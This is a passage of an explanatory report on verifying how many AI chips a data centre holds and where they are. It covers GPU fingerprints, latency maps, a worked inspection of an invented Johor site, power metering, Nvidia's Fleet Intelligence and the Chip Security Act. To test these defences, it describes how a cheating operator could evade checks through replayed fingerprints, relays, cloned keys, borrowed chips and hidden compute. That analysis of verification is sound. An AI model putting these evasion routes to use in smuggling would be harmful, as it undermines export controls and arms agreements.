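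### Checking a claimed identity

An inspector rarely has to search the whole registry, because the operator declares which chip is in each slot. If the operator says a slot holds chip 35, the inspector compares the reply from that slot with chip 35's records alone and accepts the claim if the distance between them is below a threshold. The chance of wrongly accepting a randomly chosen impostor therefore doesn't grow with the size of the registry.

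A cheating operator, however, would search for a chip that could pass as another. Suppose it wants to sell one chip and keep 10,000 others, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of passing as the one it sells. The chance that at least one would pass is 63%, and the operator could look for it by running the same seeds on all its chips before the sale. The verifier can make such a lookalike less useful by testing every chip at once, because the lookalike would have to run both its own race and the sold chip's in the time allowed for one.

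A threshold also has to allow for noise. Tee and Happel always chose the closest match among the 24 GPUs and report no error rates for a threshold. Two runs on the same GPU occasionally differed a lot, so a threshold that accepted every run from the right GPU might also accept some runs from other GPUs. Running the function twice would help here as well.

In *DrawnApart*, a longer version of their paper dated July 2026, Laor, Mehanna and colleagues show how severe this trade-off can be. They used the fingerprint to check whether a computer had the graphics hardware and driver that it claimed. With the threshold set to catch 99% of false claims, the system accepted only 19.4% of true ones. With the threshold set to catch 99.9%, it accepted only 9.0%. These rates shouldn't be applied to data centres, because measurements from a browser on a stranger's computer are much noisier than those from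 a dedicated program on an H200. But the rates are for recognising a type of GPU, which is easier than recognising an individual one.

If 1% of honest checks failed, a site with 10,000 chips would have about 100 false alarms in every round of tests. Retesting those chips with a new seed would leave about one, if the failures were due to random noise. A chip whose fingerprint had permanently changed would keep failing.

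### What latency maps identify

A race measures the chip's delays indirectly, but a program can also measure them one at a time. In *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (June 2026), Faruk and Taylan Alpay had each multiprocessor read from various parts of the GPU's memory while the others waited. This produced a latency map, a table of how many clock cycles each multiprocessor needs to reach each part.

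The map was stable on an RTX 5090, a consumer GPU. During six hours at full load, each multiprocessor's reading typically varied by 0.09 cycles, or 0.025% of the average reading. The map can also reveal the type of GPU. On an H200, the multiprocessors fell into two groups of 66, and reading from the other group's side took 31 cycles longer. On a B200, there were two groups of 74, one for each die in the package, and reading from the other die took 30 cycles longer. An older V100 showed no such division. These patterns would help an inspector catch a GPU with a false model name.

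Alpay and Alpay also report that the maps distinguished two GPUs with 100% accuracy, but one was the RTX 5090 and the other was an RTX PRO 6000, a different product with 188 multiprocessors instead of 170. An inspector who can tell these apart can't necessarily tell one H200 from another. Alpay and Alpay acknowledge this and leave the comparison of GPUs of the same model to other research.

*Non-Uniform L2 Cache Latency Across the Streaming Multiprocessors of an NVIDIA L40* (Alpay and Başaran, 2026) compared only two GPUs of the same model. The two L40s had almost the same average delay, at 277.5 and 277.8 cycles, but the correlation between their delay maps was only 0.63. A classifier told them apart every time, even after the researchers removed the difference in averages.

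They think the likely causes are manufacturing variation and the particular multiprocessors that Nvidia disabled. Which contributes more matters because the disabled multiprocessors alone could not distinguish every chip in a large registry. There are 10,296 ways to choose two multiprocessors out of 144, so a registry of 100,000 L40s would have about ten chips for each pattern. Two L40s are too few to separate the two causes.

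A latency map is also a fixed table, so an owner can replay it after selling the GPU. The L40's map covers 142 multiprocessors and 256 places in memory, so its 36,352 entries would fit in a file of about 145 kilobytes. A relay with that file could stand in for a distant GPU. Alpay and Alpay argue that their fingerprint prevents this because a relay can't reproduce the map, but their argument assumes that the relay has to measure its own hardware honestly.

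Their location test has a related gap because it timed replies from the server, not the GPU. For the B200, they timed messages from 169 computers around the world to an open network port on the server. After discarding one impossible reading, they placed the server within 44 km of the declared data centre. The certificate's hashes cover both the map and the network measurements, but they don't show that the two came from the same place. This may be good enough for a customer who suspects that a cloud company has substituted a cheaper GPU, but a smuggler would have more reason to forge the records.

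### How an owner could imitate a chip

Changing the seed prevents the simple replay that defeats a latency map, but the owner may still be able to predict the answer. Alpay and Başaran found that a short formula reproduces most of the L40's map. The formula adds an average, a number for the multiprocessor and a number for the place in memory, and explains 87% of the variation. Giving each multiprocessor and each place in memory a second number, and adding the product of the two, raises this to 98%. About 800 numbers therefore describe most of a table with 36,352 entries.

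The winner of Tee and Happel's race presumably depends on how long each multiprocessor takes to reach the shared counter, which is close to what a latency map measures. If so, a program with the map and the seed could calculate the delays and predict much of the finishing order without the GPU. Because real runs on the same GPU vary, an imperfect simulation would still pass if its errors stayed within the verifier's threshold.

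An owner who didn't understand the race could still learn to imitate it from examples. One GPU could produce almost 900,000 examples in a month at 2.9 seconds a run. Researchers have used machine learning to predict the answers of arbiter PUFs, and a GPU not designed as a PUF has no built-in protection against this. The imitation might be easier with another H200, because it would already have the right layout and its results would need only small corrections.

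The longer DrawnApart paper counts 111,110 possible challenges, each a sequence of up to five operations chosen from ten, and estimates that recording the answers to all of them at one a second would take more than 30 hours. This would slow down a criminal who has tricked someone into visiting a web page, but a chip's owner can easily spare 30 hours. Even if there are far too many challenges to record, the method is secure only if knowing some answers doesn't help to predict the others.

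Tee and Happel don't claim to have shown this. They write that doing so would probably take several rounds of attacks and improvements, and that knowing Nvidia's designs would help a great deal. Those designs are secret, so they had to develop their function by trial and error. As with SAGE, there may be shortcuts that nobody has found.

They also suggest developing many different functions, so that an owner who can imitate the known ones could still be tested with a new one. This would work only if somebody had run the new function on the chip during registration. A function invented later would have no stored answers, so inspectors would first have to run it on every chip already sold. The developers would also have to keep the new function secret for years, and its first use would reveal it to the owner.

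### Age, heat and new firmware

Transistors slow down at different rates as they wear, so when parts of a chip finish a task at nearly the same time, their order may change over five years. The published tests are much shorter. Laor and colleagues followed 21 computers for 24 days and saw accuracy fall slightly in Chrome. The RTX 5090 test lasted six hours, so it provides almost no evidence about ageing.

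Switching a device off and on can change its fingerprint more than several weeks of use does. Laor and colleagues identified ten PCs with up to 93% accuracy, but after they restarted the PCs, a classifier trained before the restart was right only 50.3% of the time. Some PCs kept their fingerprints, while others had a different one after every restart. Tee and Happel list power cycling and transport among the conditions still to be tested, and every H200 goes through both between the factory and its first inspection.

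DrawnApart found that temperature made no difference between 26.4 and 37 °C, but it has no data outside that range, and the L40 reached 63 °C under load. During an hour of full use, the L40's average delays hardly changed, but their finer details did. A classifier trained on an idle L40 to recognise individual multiprocessors was right 99.2% of the time when the GPU was idle, but only 8.5% when it was busy. Training it on measurements from a busy GPU raised the latter figure to 91.4%. This experiment tested whether locations within one chip could be identified, not the chip itself, but it shows why both phases should use the same workload.

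Tee and Happel suggest correcting for such changes or registering each chip under a range of conditions. Registering at three temperatures would increase the registration time from 12 hours to about 35.

New firmware or drivers could alter a GPU's fingerprint by changing how it assigns threads or sets its clock speed. When Laor and colleagues moved from Chrome 80 to Chrome 81 on the same hardware, accuracy fell from about 90% to 60%. An inspector could avoid some of these changes by loading a fixed set of software for the test. If an update changed the fingerprint permanently, the verifier would have to register the chip again. A dishonest operator could also blame an update for a mismatch caused by a missing chip.

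An inspector should therefore watch the new registration, after first confirming the chip's identity in some other way, such as by its ECID. Registering enough seeds for another year of daily checks would take about two hours and 20 minutes, and all the chips at a site could do it at the same time.

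## A worked inspection of a data centre

In this invented example, a company in Johor, Malaysia, declares that its data centre holds 10,000 Nvidia H200s, in 1,250 servers with eight chips each. The export licence forbids moving the chips to China, and an inspectorate wants to know whether all 10,000 are still in Johor.

### The declaration

The operator first hands over a list of its chips. Each entry gives the serial number, the ECIDs, the public key, the rack and slot, and whether the chip works. The operator lists 9,900 chips as working, 60 as idle in servers under maintenance, and 40 as broken.

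The inspectors can check whether these numbers are plausible. IAPS cites a study of 1,056 A100s and H100s at an American supercomputing centre, which replaced about 0.45% of them a year. At that rate, the Johor site would replace 45 chips a year. Forty broken chips are believable if the operator keeps dead ones until the supplier collects them, but 500 would be 11 years' worth. The rate is rough because it comes from only about five replacements a year and leaves out faults that a restart can fix. Still, it suggests that the 5% allowance in the earlier examples was generous. The inspectors will look at all 100 non-working chips in person, since an operator could otherwise sell chips and list them as broken.

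They then compare the list with the registry, which would reveal a chip that two companies had declared or a serial number that Nvidia never issued. The comparison doesn't show that any of the chips are in the building, and it needs a suitable registry. IAPS points out that US export records show how many chips a buyer has received over time, not how many it has now, and that only one class of foreign data centre has to keep inventory logs for the government.

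### Drawing the sample

Testing 10,000 chips by hand would take weeks, so the inspectors test a random sample. If a fraction p of the chips are missing, the chance that a sample of n contains none of the missing ones is about

(1 − p)^n.

If 5% of the chips are missing, a random sample of 59 has a 0.95^59, or 4.8%, chance of including none of the missing chips, so inspectors will detect the loss with about 95% probability. Detecting smaller losses requires much larger samples.

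| Chips missing, of 10,000 | Sample for a 95% chance of finding one | Sample for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 (10%) | 29 | 44 |
| 500 (5%) | 59 | 90 |
| 100 (1%) | 294 | 448 |
| 10 (0.1%) | about 2,590 | about 3,690 |
| 1 | 9,500 | 9,900 |

The size of the site hardly matters. A sample of 59 would also reveal a 5% loss from a site with 100,000 chips.

The inspectors choose 300 servers and test one randomly chosen chip in each. Testing all eight chips in each of a few servers would save time, but it is risky because a smuggler will probably sell whole servers. If 5% of the servers are missing, inspectors who test all 64 chips in a sample of eight servers will miss the loss two times in three.

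The inspectors must draw the sample after the operator has submitted its declaration. An operator who knew beforehand that they would test slot 4,117 could make sure that slot held the right chip, or list it as broken. So that the operator doesn't have to trust the inspectors to choose fairly, each side can write down a secret random number and give the other a hash of it. They then reveal both numbers and use the sum to seed a random number generator that picks the servers. Neither side can control the result, so bribing an inspector to pick convenient servers won't work.

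The chips must stay where they are from the time inspectors draw the sample until the last test. If 500 chips are missing, a sample of 59 slots will include about three empty ones. Staff could fill those with chips from slots that weren't chosen, and a simple count would find nothing wrong. An identity check would reveal the swap only if the identifiers are sound. The rule must also cover the operator's other sites, or inspectors could count the same chips twice.

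### Counting and identifying the chips

The inspectors arrive with a few hours' notice. They compare their hosts' credentials with names the company submitted in advance, as IAPS recommends. In the Supermicro case, prosecutors allege that one defendant posed as an assistant from the site's local law firm.

The inspectors walk through the halls with a map of the racks and count 1,250 servers. This rules out a half-empty building, but the servers could still be dummies.

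At each of the 300 chosen servers, the inspectors connect the selected GPU to a computer they brought and send the GPU a fresh random number to sign. They check the signature against the public key in the registry, then run a short matrix and memory test. IAPS suggests screening the chips by serial number and confirming the result with attestation, because attestation takes longer. At 20 minutes per server, ten teams can finish in ten hours.

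A dummy would fail this check because it can't compute, and a borrowed H200 would fail because it has a different key. A copied key is harder to catch. The operator could hide a small device between a borrowed GPU and the inspectors' computer, and have it sign with the missing chip's key. To detect this, the inspectors can open the server and trace the connections, or compare the GPU's fingerprint with the missing chip's if someone registered one before the sale.

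### Testing all the chips at once

The inspectorate then sets a timed challenge with enough work for 9,801 chips, 99% of the 9,900 that should be running. Having overclocked H200s in its own laboratory and given the operator its fastest code, it assumes the operator has a speed advantage of at most a factor of 1.05. By the counting bound, passing proves that at least 9,801/1.05, or about 9,330, chips took part. Adding the 100 that the inspectors examined separately gives about 9,430.

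The sample of 300 can detect much smaller losses than this. But the challenge doesn't depend on identifiers, so an operator who had copied every key would still need about 9,330 working chips to pass. The inspectorate can also repeat the challenge every week without sending anyone to Johor. It doesn't detect borrowed chips, and it detects faster substitutes such as B200s only to the extent that the memory test limits their advantage.

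The test interrupts the customers' work. A training run can save its progress and resume later, but a service that answers questions for a hospital can't stop for ten minutes. The inspectors could let one hall serve customers while they test the other, and then swap. They would have to watch the doors and disconnect the network between the halls. Otherwise the operator could use chips from one hall to help pass the other's test, and no timing method can detect such help from 50 metres away.

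### Checking the location

The inspectors can see where the 300 sampled chips are. To locate the rest, they put a landmark server in the building and use the co-location version of the challenge, which places all participating chips within 340 km if each round lasts 2.27 milliseconds. The Chinese island of Hainan is about 1,950 km away, so this rules out a relay to chips in China. The chips could still be in Singapore, just across the strait.

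Between visits, a landmark server in Singapore can time signed replies from individual chips, though cloned keys would defeat this check. A reply within 13 milliseconds can't have come from Hainan, and a chip in Johor should easily meet that limit if the signing happens outside the timed exchange.

Some sites, such as military ones, have no internet connection. Inspectors can still run the timed challenge there, because the landmark server they bring does the timing. The seed is short enough to type in by hand, and the 32-byte answer is only 64 characters long, so an inspector could copy it from the screen. The inspectors could also leave the landmark running in a sealed box to repeat the test each week and store the results, but nobody outside would learn of a failure until the next visit.

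### When honest chips fail

Chips that are present sometimes fail a test because of a loose cable, a crashed program or an overheated server. Suppose each has a 0.5% chance of failing. The sample of 300 would then produce 1.5 failures on average even if no chips were missing. The table shows what happens if the inspectors accuse the operator whenever the number of failures reaches a fixed threshold.

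| Failures needed for an accusation | Honest operator accused | Operator missing 1% passes | Operator missing 3% passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 78% | 1% | less than 0.01% |
| 3 | 19% | 17% | 0.2% |
| 5 | 2% | 53% | 2% |

With a threshold of one, the inspectors would accuse most honest operators, while with a threshold of five they would miss an operator who had sold 100 chips about half the time. If they sampled 1,200 chips and used a threshold of 12, they would accuse an honest operator about 2% of the time and miss a 1% loss about 5% of the time, but they would have four times as many chips to test.

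It is easier to investigate each failure, since a broken chip is still in its slot and a stolen one is not. For every chip that fails, the inspectors can:

1. Repeat the test with a new random number, in case the fault was temporary.
2. Replace the cables and try again.
3. Take the chip out and read its ECID. If they can't read it, they send the chip to a laboratory that both sides accept.
4. If the chip is absent, or is the wrong one, ask for the repair and sales records and confirm them with the other company.
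5. If there is still no explanation, keep the doors closed and test a much larger sample.

Failures can also come in groups. If every chip in one rack fails, the likely cause is a network switch, and the inspectors can connect the rack to another switch. In the co-location test, a single broken switch could delay all 9,900 chips, so the operator should get another attempt with a new seed.

Suppose three of the 300 chips fail in Johor. One passes on the second attempt. Another is dead, but its ECID is correct. The third slot holds an H200 that isn't on the declared list. The operator says it replaced the original last week and forgot to update the list. If the supplier confirms that it has the original, the inspectors have found no missing chips, and they can be 95% confident that fewer than 100 of the 10,000 are missing. If the supplier never received it, one sampled chip is missing, and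 the inspectors can be 95% confident only that the total missing is no more than about 155.

If the inspectors can't settle a dispute, the operator's government may have to deal with it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists increasingly severe responses to ambiguous evidence. The verifier could ask for clarification, carry out a focused investigation, demand more intrusive checks for a limited purpose, demand a temporary shutdown of some clusters, or impose partial penalties. *Article VII*, part of a draft treaty on AI, would go further. If inspectors could not get enough assurance about what the chips were being used for, the operator would have to switch them off, and inspectors would keep checking that they stayed off.

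### Seals, cameras and return visits

Before leaving, the inspectors put numbered tamper-evident seals on the racks and install cameras at the doors. The operator will have to break seals to make repairs, about once every eight days just to replace dead GPUs. It can do this in front of a camera, record the reason, and keep the old chip for the next visit.

IAPS cites the International Atomic Energy Agency's surveillance cameras, which are in tamper-indicating housings, as an example. It also recommends that each camera sign its footage with its own key and be in view of another camera. Software can now generate convincing video in real time, so an operator might replace the live feed with a fake. To check for this, an inspector watching remotely can ask staff to do something unexpected, such as hold up a code. IAPS also suggests laser scanners that detect movement around the equipment, because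 an operator would then have to fake two kinds of measurement at once.

The inspectors should return at random times. With a visit every 60 days, the operator could sell 500 chips after one visit and borrow replacements shortly before the next. If there were instead a 1 in 60 chance of a visit each day, there would still be about six visits a year, but a visit would be as likely the day after an inspection as two months later. An operator who sold chips would have a 22% chance of going 90 days without a visit, and a 5% chance of going 180 days. Each visit can use a smaller sample, because the inspectors can combine results across visits. Five visits with 59 chips each have about the same chance of detecting a lasting loss of 1% of the chips as one visit with 295.

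IAPS also proposes asking the operator to send randomly chosen chips to a nearby US embassy or consulate within 24 to 48 hours. This saves the inspectors a journey, and IAPS argues that the short deadline helps confirm that the chips were already in the country. That is only partly true in Johor, because a courier could fly a few chips in from China in less than a day. Requesting more chips would make this harder.

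The table shows how each check deals with the main deceptions. None of the checks in the middle columns detects chips the operator hasn't declared.

| Deception | Identity check on the sample | Timed challenge for all chips | Location timing | What could still get through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dummy servers | Detects them | Detects them if there are more than about 6% | A dummy can't reply | A small number outside the sample |
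| Borrowed chips | Detects them by their keys | Doesn't detect them | Doesn't detect them if they are on site | A small number outside the sample |
| Relays to distant chips | Detects them when inspectors open the server | Detects them if rounds are short | Limits the distance | Chips at a nearby site |
| Cloned keys | Detects them only if inspectors find the device that signs | Doesn't rely on keys | Doesn't detect them | Cloned keys combined with borrowed chips |
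| Faster substitutes | Detects them by their model and keys | Detects them only partly, through the memory test | Doesn't detect them | A small number outside the sample |
| Extra undeclared chips | Doesn't detect them | Doesn't detect them | Doesn't detect them | Any number |

### Whose computer checks the answers

The operator in Johor might reasonably accept the inspectorate's equipment, but under a treaty between rivals, each side would suspect the other's chips of containing hidden functions for spying or cheating.

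Baker and colleagues suggest two ways to deal with this. For small devices, both sides could agree on a simple, public design and take apart a random sample of the finished products. For larger computations, they propose a "trusted cluster", in which the verifier supplies and operates the computers while the prover controls the room and everything that leaves it, including radio signals. Harack, Trager and colleagues' *Verification for International AI Governance* similarly proposes a data centre that both sides have verified, where they could run checks without revealing their secrets.

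Counting chips requires less equipment than this. The test computer has to send a seed, keep time and check a sample of matrix products. Each side can bring its own computer and check the same answers with its own random vectors. Because the arithmetic uses integers, both computers should get the same result. If one side claims that a product is wrong, it can point to a single incorrect entry. For 8,192 × 8,192 matrices, anyone can recompute that entry on an ordinary laptop with 8,192 multiplications.

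The operator also has to protect its customers' data. It can read the test program in advance, clear the GPUs' memory before the test, and disconnect the storage drives. The inspectors need to send in only the seed and receive only the answers and the sampled products. Operator staff can accompany them throughout, as hosts did during nuclear inspections. Baker and colleagues note that a list of the chips someone owns is less sensitive than a record of how they use those chips, which could reveal a company's models and code. Counting the chips requires only the list, though a military operator may not want to reveal even that.

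### Undeclared chips and the electricity meter

None of the tests above would expose an operator who had 12,000 H200s, declared 10,000 and kept the other 2,000 in a locked room.

The inspectors can search the building. Baker and colleagues mention an IAEA practice called design information verification, in which inspectors visit a nuclear site during construction to check that it has no hidden rooms or pipes. In an existing data centre, inspectors can compare the floor plan with the actual dimensions and trace the power cables.

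They can also compare the site's electricity use with what the declared chips should need. Scher and Thiergart call this power accounting in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, and estimate that 5,000 H100s need about 6 megawatts, or 1.2 kilowatts each, including a share of the other equipment. An H200 uses about as much power as an H100, so the Johor site should draw around 12 megawatts at full load.

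Suppose this estimate could be wrong by 5% in either direction because of the weather, the cooling system and the chips' workload. Each chip then accounts for between 1.14 and 1.26 kilowatts. If the meter reads 12.6 megawatts, the site could have 10,000 chips using 1.26 kilowatts each, or about 11,050 using 1.14. The reading is consistent with an honest declaration, but also with about 1,050 undeclared chips.

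The inspectors could reduce the error by measuring during the timed challenge, when they know exactly what the declared chips are doing. With an error of 2%, a reading at the top of the honest range would leave room for only about 400 extra chips. But the operator could switch the extra chips off for ten minutes, so the meter has to run all year. During the year, the declared chips will sometimes be idle, and undeclared chips could then use the power that the idle ones save. Scher and Thiergart add that the method is difficult at sites that mix old and new chips, or AI chips and other computers. The inspectors would also have to meter any generators.

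An error of 5% may be optimistic when the operator is trying to deceive the meter. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, studied a related problem, in which the operator runs hidden work on declared chips. The energy needed for each operation depends on the number format, the data, the voltage and where the data are stored, all of which the operator controls. An operator can therefore do the declared work efficiently and use the saved energy for something else, while the total stays within what an honest operator might have used. In simplified form, the hidden work is at most

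(highest honest energy − lowest possible energy for the declared work) / lowest energy per hidden operation.

Kimpson and colleagues also require the hidden work to fit into the time that the declared work leaves free. They measured the energy ranges on A100s and expressed the possible hidden work as a fraction of all the work the chips could have done in the declared number format. In the worst case, a perfect meter could not rule out hidden work of 1.16 times that amount. The figure can exceed 1 because hidden work may use a faster format. This is a cautious upper limit, but they also found a way to hide at least 0.41 times that amount. With the strictest extra conditions, which include letting the verifier rerun the declared work, the upper limit fell to 0.059. Undeclared chips could use the same spare energy without waiting for the declared chips to finish.

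The undeclared chips may not be in Johor. IAPS notes that the IAEA's early inspections concentrated on known facilities, which contributed to its failure to detect Iraq's secret nuclear weapons programme. The agency later began considering a wider range of information about each country. For AI chips, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes starting with the sales records of manufacturers and distributors. It argues that even classified government projects probably bought their chips through traceable channels at some point.

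Electricity data could help find the largest sites. A data centre with hundreds of thousands of chips uses about as much power as a small city, according to the same proposal. Scher and Thiergart doubt that this would work for smaller ones, since 5,000 H100s use about as much electricity as 5,500 American homes, and around 500 data centres already have a capacity above 10 megawatts. They recommend tracking chips from the factory instead of searching for secret data centres. How many chips inspectors can miss depends on the agreement's purpose. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) points out that running a finished model takes relatively few chips, so inspectors would have to monitor nearly all the relevant clusters to enforce a rule about running models.

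### How soon inspections could begin

Scher and Thiergart, Baker and colleagues, and Harack and colleagues treat chip counts as one part of a larger system for verifying what AI developers do, but they differ in how much they would rely on inspections.

Scher and Thiergart would rely on them most, at least at first. Their near-term plan resembles the Johor inspection, with a registry, a physical check of a random sample, and cameras and guarded exits if chips might move between visits. They think governments could set up a registry and begin counting chips in less than a year. They allow two to four years for ping-based location checks because they are unsure whether current chips protect their keys well enough against a state. IAPS expects that delay-based checks could be ready in about a year, but it focuses mainly on smugglers and accepts methods that a determined cheat could evade.

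These are estimates of technical readiness. Scher and Thiergart assume political will comparable to the American response to the 11 September 2001 attacks, and report low confidence in most of their ratings. Ansari also considers physical inspections "currently deployable", but notes that they are labour-intensive and can't provide continuous monitoring. He cites an earlier assessment that the most demanding audits, which combine short-notice visits, destructive testing of hardware samples and continuous monitoring, are not yet feasible.

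Baker and colleagues give inspections a smaller role. They class data-centre cameras and searches for undeclared clusters as supplementary measures, which are either too limited or too easy to evade to suffice alone. To rule out hidden clusters, they would track random samples of chips from manufacture to destruction, and also rely on whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence agencies. The Johor inspection would be one step in that tracking. They also expect that the security features in current and next-generation AI chips will probably not be robust, which is a reason to keep the timed challenge, since it works without a secret key. Their report is a working paper that has not been peer reviewed.

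Harack and colleagues conclude that states can't yet verify rules about the computations in data centres, but could after five years of serious effort. Scher and Thiergart's estimate of less than a year is compatible with this, because counting chips is easier than establishing what they compute. However, Harack and colleagues assume that developers will be able to train large models across many small data centres with little loss of efficiency. If they are right, inspectors would have to visit small sites as well as large ones. To detect whether 5% of the chips were missing at each of 100 sites with 100 chips, inspectors would need to test about 45 chips per site, or 4,500 in all, compared with 59 at a single site with 10,000 chips.

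## Chip checks in export enforcement

In early December 2026, American export enforcement used much simpler checks than the inspectors in Johor did. Officials and exporters visited some of the sites where chips were supposed to be. Nvidia offered data centres a monitoring program called Fleet Intelligence, which it had just decided to make compulsory for some foreign customers. Congress was close to passing the Chip Security Act, which would require some kind of check on AI chips sent abroad.

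### What Fleet Intelligence collects

Most of Fleet Intelligence has nothing to do with smuggling. Nvidia's launch post presents it as a free service that helps data centres find overheating, wasted power and failing parts. It works roughly as follows:

1. The operator installs a program, the agent, on each server and enrols the server with Nvidia's online service.
2. The agent reads the GPUs' temperature, power, clock speed, memory use and errors, and collects similar information about the rest of the server.
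3. It sends health data every minute and updates its inventory every hour, unless the operator changes these settings.
4. Once a day, on newer GPUs, it gets a signed report on the GPU's firmware and settings. Nvidia's attestation service compares the report with the expected values and returns a pass or a fail.

Nvidia's *Architecture* shows that the ordinary readings pass through three layers of software on the server, which the operator controls, before they reach the agent. Nvidia has published the agent's source code, so customers can see what it sends, but an operator could write an altered copy that still lists GPUs the operator has sold.

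The signed report is much harder to fake because it depends on a key inside the GPU. According to Nvidia's *Usage*, an enrolled agent stores an address for a "nonce", a random number used only once, so Nvidia's service seems to supply the number.

However, Nvidia's setup guide, *RPM Installation*, limits this attestation to Blackwell and newer GPUs. The launch post lists Hopper, Blackwell and Vera Rubin (Nvidia's newest generation) as supported, and the agent's preliminary check also accepts the older Ampere and Ada Lovelace GPUs. An H100 or H200, both Hopper GPUs, can therefore appear in the inventory without signing anything. Of the three models named in the Supermicro indictment, only the B200 would attest. In a December 2025 Reuters report, carried by Deccan Chronicle as *Nvidia Builds Location Verification Tech That Could Help Fight Chip Smuggling*, an Nvidia official said the company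 was examining options for the older chips, but the report gives no date for a remedy.

The operator can turn off attestation with one setting, listed in Nvidia's *Configuration*, and remove a server from the service with one command. These options make sense for a customer who installed the program for their own benefit. In a compulsory scheme, Nvidia would have to treat a server that stops reporting as a possible diversion and investigate.

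### Where the location comes from

The dashboard groups servers into "compute zones". Nvidia's *Fleet Intelligence User Guide (v1.1)* explains that a zone is a group of machines in similar locations, such as a data centre, state or country, and that the customer assigns machines to it. Nvidia's *Inventory* describes a later version in which the agent sends the zone to the service, but the operator still has to type it in. The label is optional, and the operator can overwrite it at any time. A company could move a server to another country and leave the label unchanged.

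In December 2025 the Nvidia official told Reuters that the software would also estimate a chip's location from the delay in communicating with Nvidia's servers, about as accurately as other internet services can. Neither the launch post nor these guides explain how Nvidia measures the delay or where its servers are.

The agent can send its data through a proxy, a computer that passes messages on. In the usual arrangement for encrypted traffic, the proxy makes its own network connection to the service, so timing that connection would locate the proxy and not the GPU. Nvidia could instead time the interval between sending a random number and receiving the GPU's signed report. But if the GPU and server took half a second to produce the report, the delay would be too long to rule out any country. Nvidia would need a faster exchange that left signing out of the timed part.

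### The announcement of 30 November

On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that neoclouds (companies that specialise in renting out GPUs) outside the US would have to use Fleet Intelligence. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that administers export controls, uses the tool's records in its audits, according to *Nvidia export compliance push aims to 'protect American technology'* (Stanciuc, 2026). Nvidia also said it would keep checking customers' sites after delivery, and it created the post of chief compliance officer.

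CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reports that the requirement applies to "some" overseas providers, while Stanciuc mentions no exceptions. Neither CBS News nor The Business Times' *Nvidia to expand national security, export control compliance* gives a start date, a penalty for refusing, or the method of checking location. Nvidia could refuse to sell more chips to a provider that switched the agent off, which would be a serious threat to a company whose business is renting them out, but it is unclear from these accounts whether Nvidia intends to do so.

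Nvidia said the tool already covered more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs, ten times the size of the Johor site. The press accounts don't break this figure down by country or GPU generation, so it doesn't show how many exported GPUs are signing reports. It may also include some of Nvidia's own machines, since the company runs hundreds of thousands of GPUs in its cloud service, according to the launch post.

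The requirement is a considerable change. Less than a year earlier, Nvidia had described the software as an "opt-in, customer-installed service".

### Fleet Intelligence and the five questions

The table compares the tool with the five questions that a chip count has to answer.

| Question | Blackwell and Vera Rubin GPUs | Hopper GPUs, such as the H200 |
|---|---|---|
| Is it a working chip of the claimed model? | A signed report shows that a genuine GPU is switched on | The server's software reports that it is |
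| Is it the chip that the exporter sold? | Yes, if Nvidia compares its key with the sales records | Only the server's software identifies it |
| How many are there? | At least as many as sign reports | As many as the agent lists |
| Is it at the declared site? | The operator's label, possibly with a delay estimate | The operator's label, possibly with a delay estimate |
| Will it still be there next month? | Daily signed reports, while the agent runs | Hourly inventories, while the agent runs |

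The last row shows what is probably the tool's greatest strength. If an operator sold GPUs from a working data centre, the GPUs' daily reports would stop once somebody unplugged the servers, whereas an inspector might not discover they were gone until the next visit.

Fleet Intelligence doesn't include a timed computation challenge. The components listed in *Configuration* only measure what a GPU is already doing, such as its utilisation and power use. The chip count therefore depends entirely on the keys and the server's software, and the tool would not detect copied keys.

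The answers go first to the operator, who sees them on a dashboard, and to Nvidia, which runs the service. BIS can use the records in an audit. A foreign government checking the same chips would have to trust Nvidia, so the arrangement suits export enforcement much better than a treaty between rivals.

The tool also does not help with boxed servers, whether real or dummy. A buyer with a warehouse full of either would have no servers enrolled. Nvidia would notice this if it compared enrolments with sales, but would then have to send someone to look inside the boxes.

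### What the Chip Security Act would require

The Chip Security Act dates from May 2025. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a version in March 2026 (Rehman, 2026, *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*). In June, Bill Huizenga, a Republican congressman from Michigan, offered a similar text as an amendment to the House's annual defence bill. *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026) would give the Commerce Department a year from enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" for covered chips sent to a foreign country or transferred within one.

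The House Rules Committee's July 2025 draft of the *Chip Security Act* defines the covered chips by their export classification, mainly 3A090 for advanced AI chips and 4A090 for computers that contain them. This draft and Huizenga's both exclude products that are neither designed nor marketed for AI data centres, and Huizenga's also exempts chips inside the United States.

Several kinds of mechanism would count:

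- periodic audits or inventories at the buyer's approved site
- periodic certifications, by an American company or another that Commerce considers reliable, that all the chips are accounted for
- ping-based checks through a trusted landmark server
- in the 2025 draft, any other method that Commerce decides can verify a chip's location with significant confidence

The certifications, which the 2026 text calls "attestations", are statements by a company and do not require a signature from any chip. They suit an American cloud company with its own data centre abroad, because the certifying company must keep continuous control of the chips, including their operation, repair and disposal. A firm that sells servers to a foreign buyer would normally have given up that control.

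The Commerce Department could choose different mechanisms for different regions and companies, so pings are optional and a yearly audit might satisfy the law. Rehman, who disclaims legal expertise, objects that the audits need only be "periodic". This is a fair criticism, because an operator who knows the date of a visit can borrow chips for it. But Commerce could still require random visits in its regulations.

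The 2025 draft would have required licensed exporters to promptly report any credible information that a chip was in the wrong place, had gone to the wrong user or had been tampered with. Huizenga's text instead lets Commerce require a report whenever a mechanism fails, after a reasonable time for repairs, to confirm that a chip has not gone to a prohibited destination. This would catch more cases, since a chip that stops responding would be reportable even without evidence of smuggling. However, Commerce "may" include the duty in its final rule, so it could also leave it out.

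Commerce could also keep a record of each chip's location and current user and require companies to supply the information, though the text again does not oblige it to do so. Most of the identity checks depend on such a registry.

If the bill became law at the end of 2026, Commerce would have to propose regulations by late September 2027 and finish them by the end of that year. In a second stage, Commerce would have two years to assess stronger mechanisms and up to two more to require them, which could take until the end of 2030. Rehman considers this far too slow, though Commerce could act sooner. Commerce could also waive any of the requirements, with 30 days' notice to Congress, if it found, among other things, that they unduly burdened American competitiveness.

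### The defence bill and the hearings

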